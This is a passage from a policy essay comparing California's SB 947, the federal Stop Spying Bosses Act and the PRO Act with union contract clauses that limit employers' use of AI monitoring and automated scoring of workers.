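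Neither bill has come close to passing. The House version of the Stop Spying Bosses Act went to committee on 23 June, according to LegiScan's *Stop Spying Bosses Act* (2026), and unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The sponsors are nearly all Democrats, who will control the next Congress and could at least hold votes. The bills would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

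### The duties compared with the six contract provisions

The table matches the California law and the federal monitoring bill, as EPIC summarizes it, with the six provisions in the 2025 survey.

| Contract provision | SB 947 | Stop Spying Bosses Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Only with the disciplinary decision | Employer must disclose what it collects |
| Explanation | Partly; the notice identifies software as the main basis | Employer must disclose how it uses the data |
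| Limits on collection | None, though it bans some uses, such as inferring race or religion | Only strictly necessary data |
| Access | A description of the data, on request | Yes |
| Correction | None, but the employer can't act on output its reviewer finds inaccurate | Yes |
| Dispute | A person to contact, but no appeal | None listed; the No Robot Bosses Act has an appeal |

The federal bill would give every worker most of what a good contract gives a union member. SB 947 mainly applies when an employer punishes a worker. It does not require human review when a worker loses weekend shifts or a raise because of a software-generated score, since neither loss is normally discipline.

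In a nonunion version of the call-center example, a California employer fires the agent in August 2027 over a run of low tone scores. A reviewer should have listened to the recordings first, and could not have let the scores stand after hearing an accent rather than irritation. But the law does not say how thorough the review must be, so a hurried reviewer might glance at her personnel file, find an old complaint and treat it as corroboration.

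Even a careful review may not save her job, because she works at will. SB 947 regulates how an employer uses software to reach a decision but does not require the employer to have a good reason for it.

The law does help the agent with evidence. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system, or that it followed the rules. But the system's use is difficult to show, because an employer that insists the supervisor made the decision will not send the notice, and the agent may never learn that software was involved.

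AB 1883 might protect her better by barring the employer from scoring her tone at all. That depends on whether rating a voice as irritated counts as inferring an emotion, which it plainly seems to, and on how regulators and courts interpret any exceptions.

### How a law differs from a contract clause

A law has the advantage of covering more workers than a contract clause, which applies to one bargaining unit. SB 947 applies to public and private employers of every size, according to the employment law firm CDF Labor Law (2026).

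A union contract usually has stronger enforcement than a law. A steward who knows the workplace can file a grievance the same week, and an arbitrator can order the employer to rehire a worker with back pay. SB 947 allows the Labor Commissioner to investigate, while an earlier draft required the commissioner to enforce the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, less than many workers earn in a week, although a court can also award punitive damages and attorneys' fees. Employees may be able to sue for penalties on the state's behalf under an older California law, the Private Attorneys General Act, but nonunion workers would have to learn of the violation without a steward's help.

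A law also has to fit nurses, truck drivers and programmers, so its terms tend to be general. SB 947, for example, does not define "primarily". A call-center contract can allow eight monitored calls a month, which leaves little room for dispute. The UPS driver with the faulty seat-belt switch has a contract that names telematics and forbids discipline based solely on it. SB 947 covers systems that use data analytics or AI to issue a score, classification or recommendation. It excludes databases and datasets, so it might not cover a plain log of when a belt was fastened.

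Contracts should be easier to update than laws, since the two sides renegotiate them every few years. McNerney introduced SB 7 in December 2024, and its successor takes effect 31 months later. But New York's new hotel contract runs for eight years, so unions aren't always quicker. Congress could make federal law somewhat easier to update by letting an agency write the detailed rules, as the Stop Spying Bosses Act would. The rules would then depend on who runs the agency, as they do at the National Labor Relations Board.

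### The PRO Act and proposals to strengthen bargaining

The Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act would leave rules on AMS tools to contract negotiators and make it easier for workers to get a union and a contract. It would increase penalties for union busting and protect workers who organize their colleagues, according to the Center for American Progress. If a new union had no first contract after 90 days of bargaining, either side could call in a mediator, and after another 30 days an arbitration panel could impose a two-year contract. This could give new unions an earlier first chance to win an AMS provision.

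The House passed the PRO Act in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate never did. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, the AFL-CIO's legislative director, Jody Calemine, defended it against Republican critics for more than two hours (Gruenberg 2026, *AFL-CIO’s Calemine defends PRO Act vs GOP union-bashing*). The day before, In These Times' *There's Never Been a Better Time to Pass the PRO Act* urged unions to press the incoming Democratic Congress to make it a priority.

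The PRO Act is also the main recommendation in *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a brief the Economic Policy Institute published on 30 November 2026 with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups. In it, Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders argue that workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs, and that they need unions to win protections because the labor market already favors employers. They note that unions have won limits on surveillance.

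An earlier joint brief, the Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, recommends a longer list of measures. It calls on Congress to clarify that workers have a right to bargain over AI. Employers would have to disclose their monitoring and automated decision systems in a form that workers' representatives can act on. The brief also recommends that Congress ban emotion recognition at work and require that workers get a chance to correct faulty data and adequate warning before a dismissal in which AI played a part.

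Clarifying the right to bargain would be a small change, but it would greatly help existing unions, which now have to rely on a case about hidden cameras and could still lose because of an old management-rights clause. Requiring a warning before dismissal would matter more to workers without a union. It would give at-will workers part of the protection that union members get from just cause, and SB 947 has no similar requirement.

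Stronger bargaining rights alone would leave most workers without these protections for a long time. Even if the PRO Act doubled private-sector union membership to 11.8 percent, and 38 percent of those members reported a contract provision on automated management and surveillance, that would be only 4.5 percent of private-sector workers.

Sectoral bargaining could reach many more workers, because a single agreement would cover all the employers in an industry, including those whose workers never formed a union. The Economic Policy Institute suggests that Congress consider it, and the Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that high union membership alone is sometimes not enough. Sectoral bargaining would depart much further from American practice than the PRO Act would, and an industry-wide agreement would lose some of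 the local detail that makes a good contract clause useful.

### The case against regulation

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and potential penalties. CDF Labor Law points out that the law's definition of an automated decision system covers far more than products sold as AI. A shop with six employees that ranks its sales staff with a statistical tool could be using such a system.

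Costs depend less on the definition than on what triggers the duties. The corroboration and notice rules require something of the shop owner only if she relies mainly on the ranking to discipline someone. She must then check another source of information, which a sensible employer would do anyway, and send a short notice. The objection was stronger against SB 7, whose notice requirement would have applied before anything had gone wrong. Congress could also exempt very small employers, as the House version of the No Robot Bosses Act does.

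Another objection is that existing law already forbids the worst abuses. In March 2025, Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, vetoed a bill on high-risk AI that covered access to employment, among other matters. He cited existing laws on discrimination, privacy and data use, and also feared that the bill would burden small firms. Steffens noted in testimony to a House committee that federal labor law already prohibits spying on employees to suppress union organizing.

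These laws leave a gap, though, because an employer that fires someone over an inaccurate tone score may have relied on faulty software without discriminating against her or punishing her for organizing. Enforcement is weak even where the law is clear, since an employer caught spying on organizers normally pays no fine under the National Labor Relations Act.

Walton, who also testified to the House committee, said employers have used data to manage people for decades and called this "nothing new". Walton urged employers to be fully transparent about their tools and to involve employees in adopting them, and warned that those who don't "will lose good employees". That risk may be enough to discipline bad employers without a law when their workers are software engineers with several job offers. Warehouse workers are less free to leave, and neither group can object to monitoring they don't know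 about. A disclosure law should place little burden on employers who are already transparent.

The safety argument is strongest against strict limits on data collection. A wristband that warns a roofer of heat strain is useful, but an employer could manage without it, so a lawyer might advise that its data isn't "strictly necessary". Congress should make clear that such devices are allowed and bar employers from using the readings in discipline, much as the UPS contract does with driver-facing sensors. SB 947 poses less of a problem. A warehouse can still use software to detect reckless forklift driving and stop the forklift at once, but it has to involve a human before it punishes the driver.

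### Whether laws support or replace bargaining

A law can give a union information and leverage that it would otherwise have to bargain for, as Norway's data protection law did in the dispute over screen recording. When SB 947 takes effect, a fired union member in California may receive a letter saying the decision was based mainly on software. Her steward would then know to ask for the scores and the data behind them.

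A legal minimum also means that unions do not have to give up wages to get the same protection. In *Metropolitan Life v. Massachusetts* (1985), the Supreme Court held that federal labor law does not stop states from setting minimum terms that unions would otherwise have to negotiate. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* argues that workers need both legal minimums and collective bargaining, partly because constraints on employers push them to invest in workers' skills.

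A weak law risks becoming the most an employer will offer. If a union asks a New York company for 60 days' notice of new monitoring software, the company can reply that it already gives every new hire the notice the state requires. The union can insist on more, but it has to explain why the legislature's standard isn't good enough, and a union with little bargaining power may drop the demand. It is unclear how often this happens, but researchers could compare New York contracts signed before and after May 2022 with contracts from a state that has no such law.

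SB 947 also does not apply to workers whose union contract explicitly waives it, sets wages and working conditions, and "provides protection from algorithmic management". A strong union could give up the law's after-the-fact notice in exchange for a right to advance notice and a ban on tone scoring. But the law does not define "protection", so an employer might offer only a small raise and one vague sentence about responsible use of technology in return for the waiver. California unions would be wise to refuse such a waiver unless the contract is clearly better than the statute.

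Contracts can also influence laws. SB 947's ban on relying solely on software resembles the 2023 UPS clause on tracking data, and people interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* expected union gains to be a testing ground for federal policy. Contracts may outlast some of the laws. According to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Pushes AI Protections in Work Contracts* (2026), the White House proposed in the spring of 2026 that Congress overturn state AI regulations, and union leaders criticized the proposal. If Congress overturned them, nonunion workers in California could lose SB 947's protections, while a private employer that had promised its union to verify automated scores would generally still have to do so until the contract expired.
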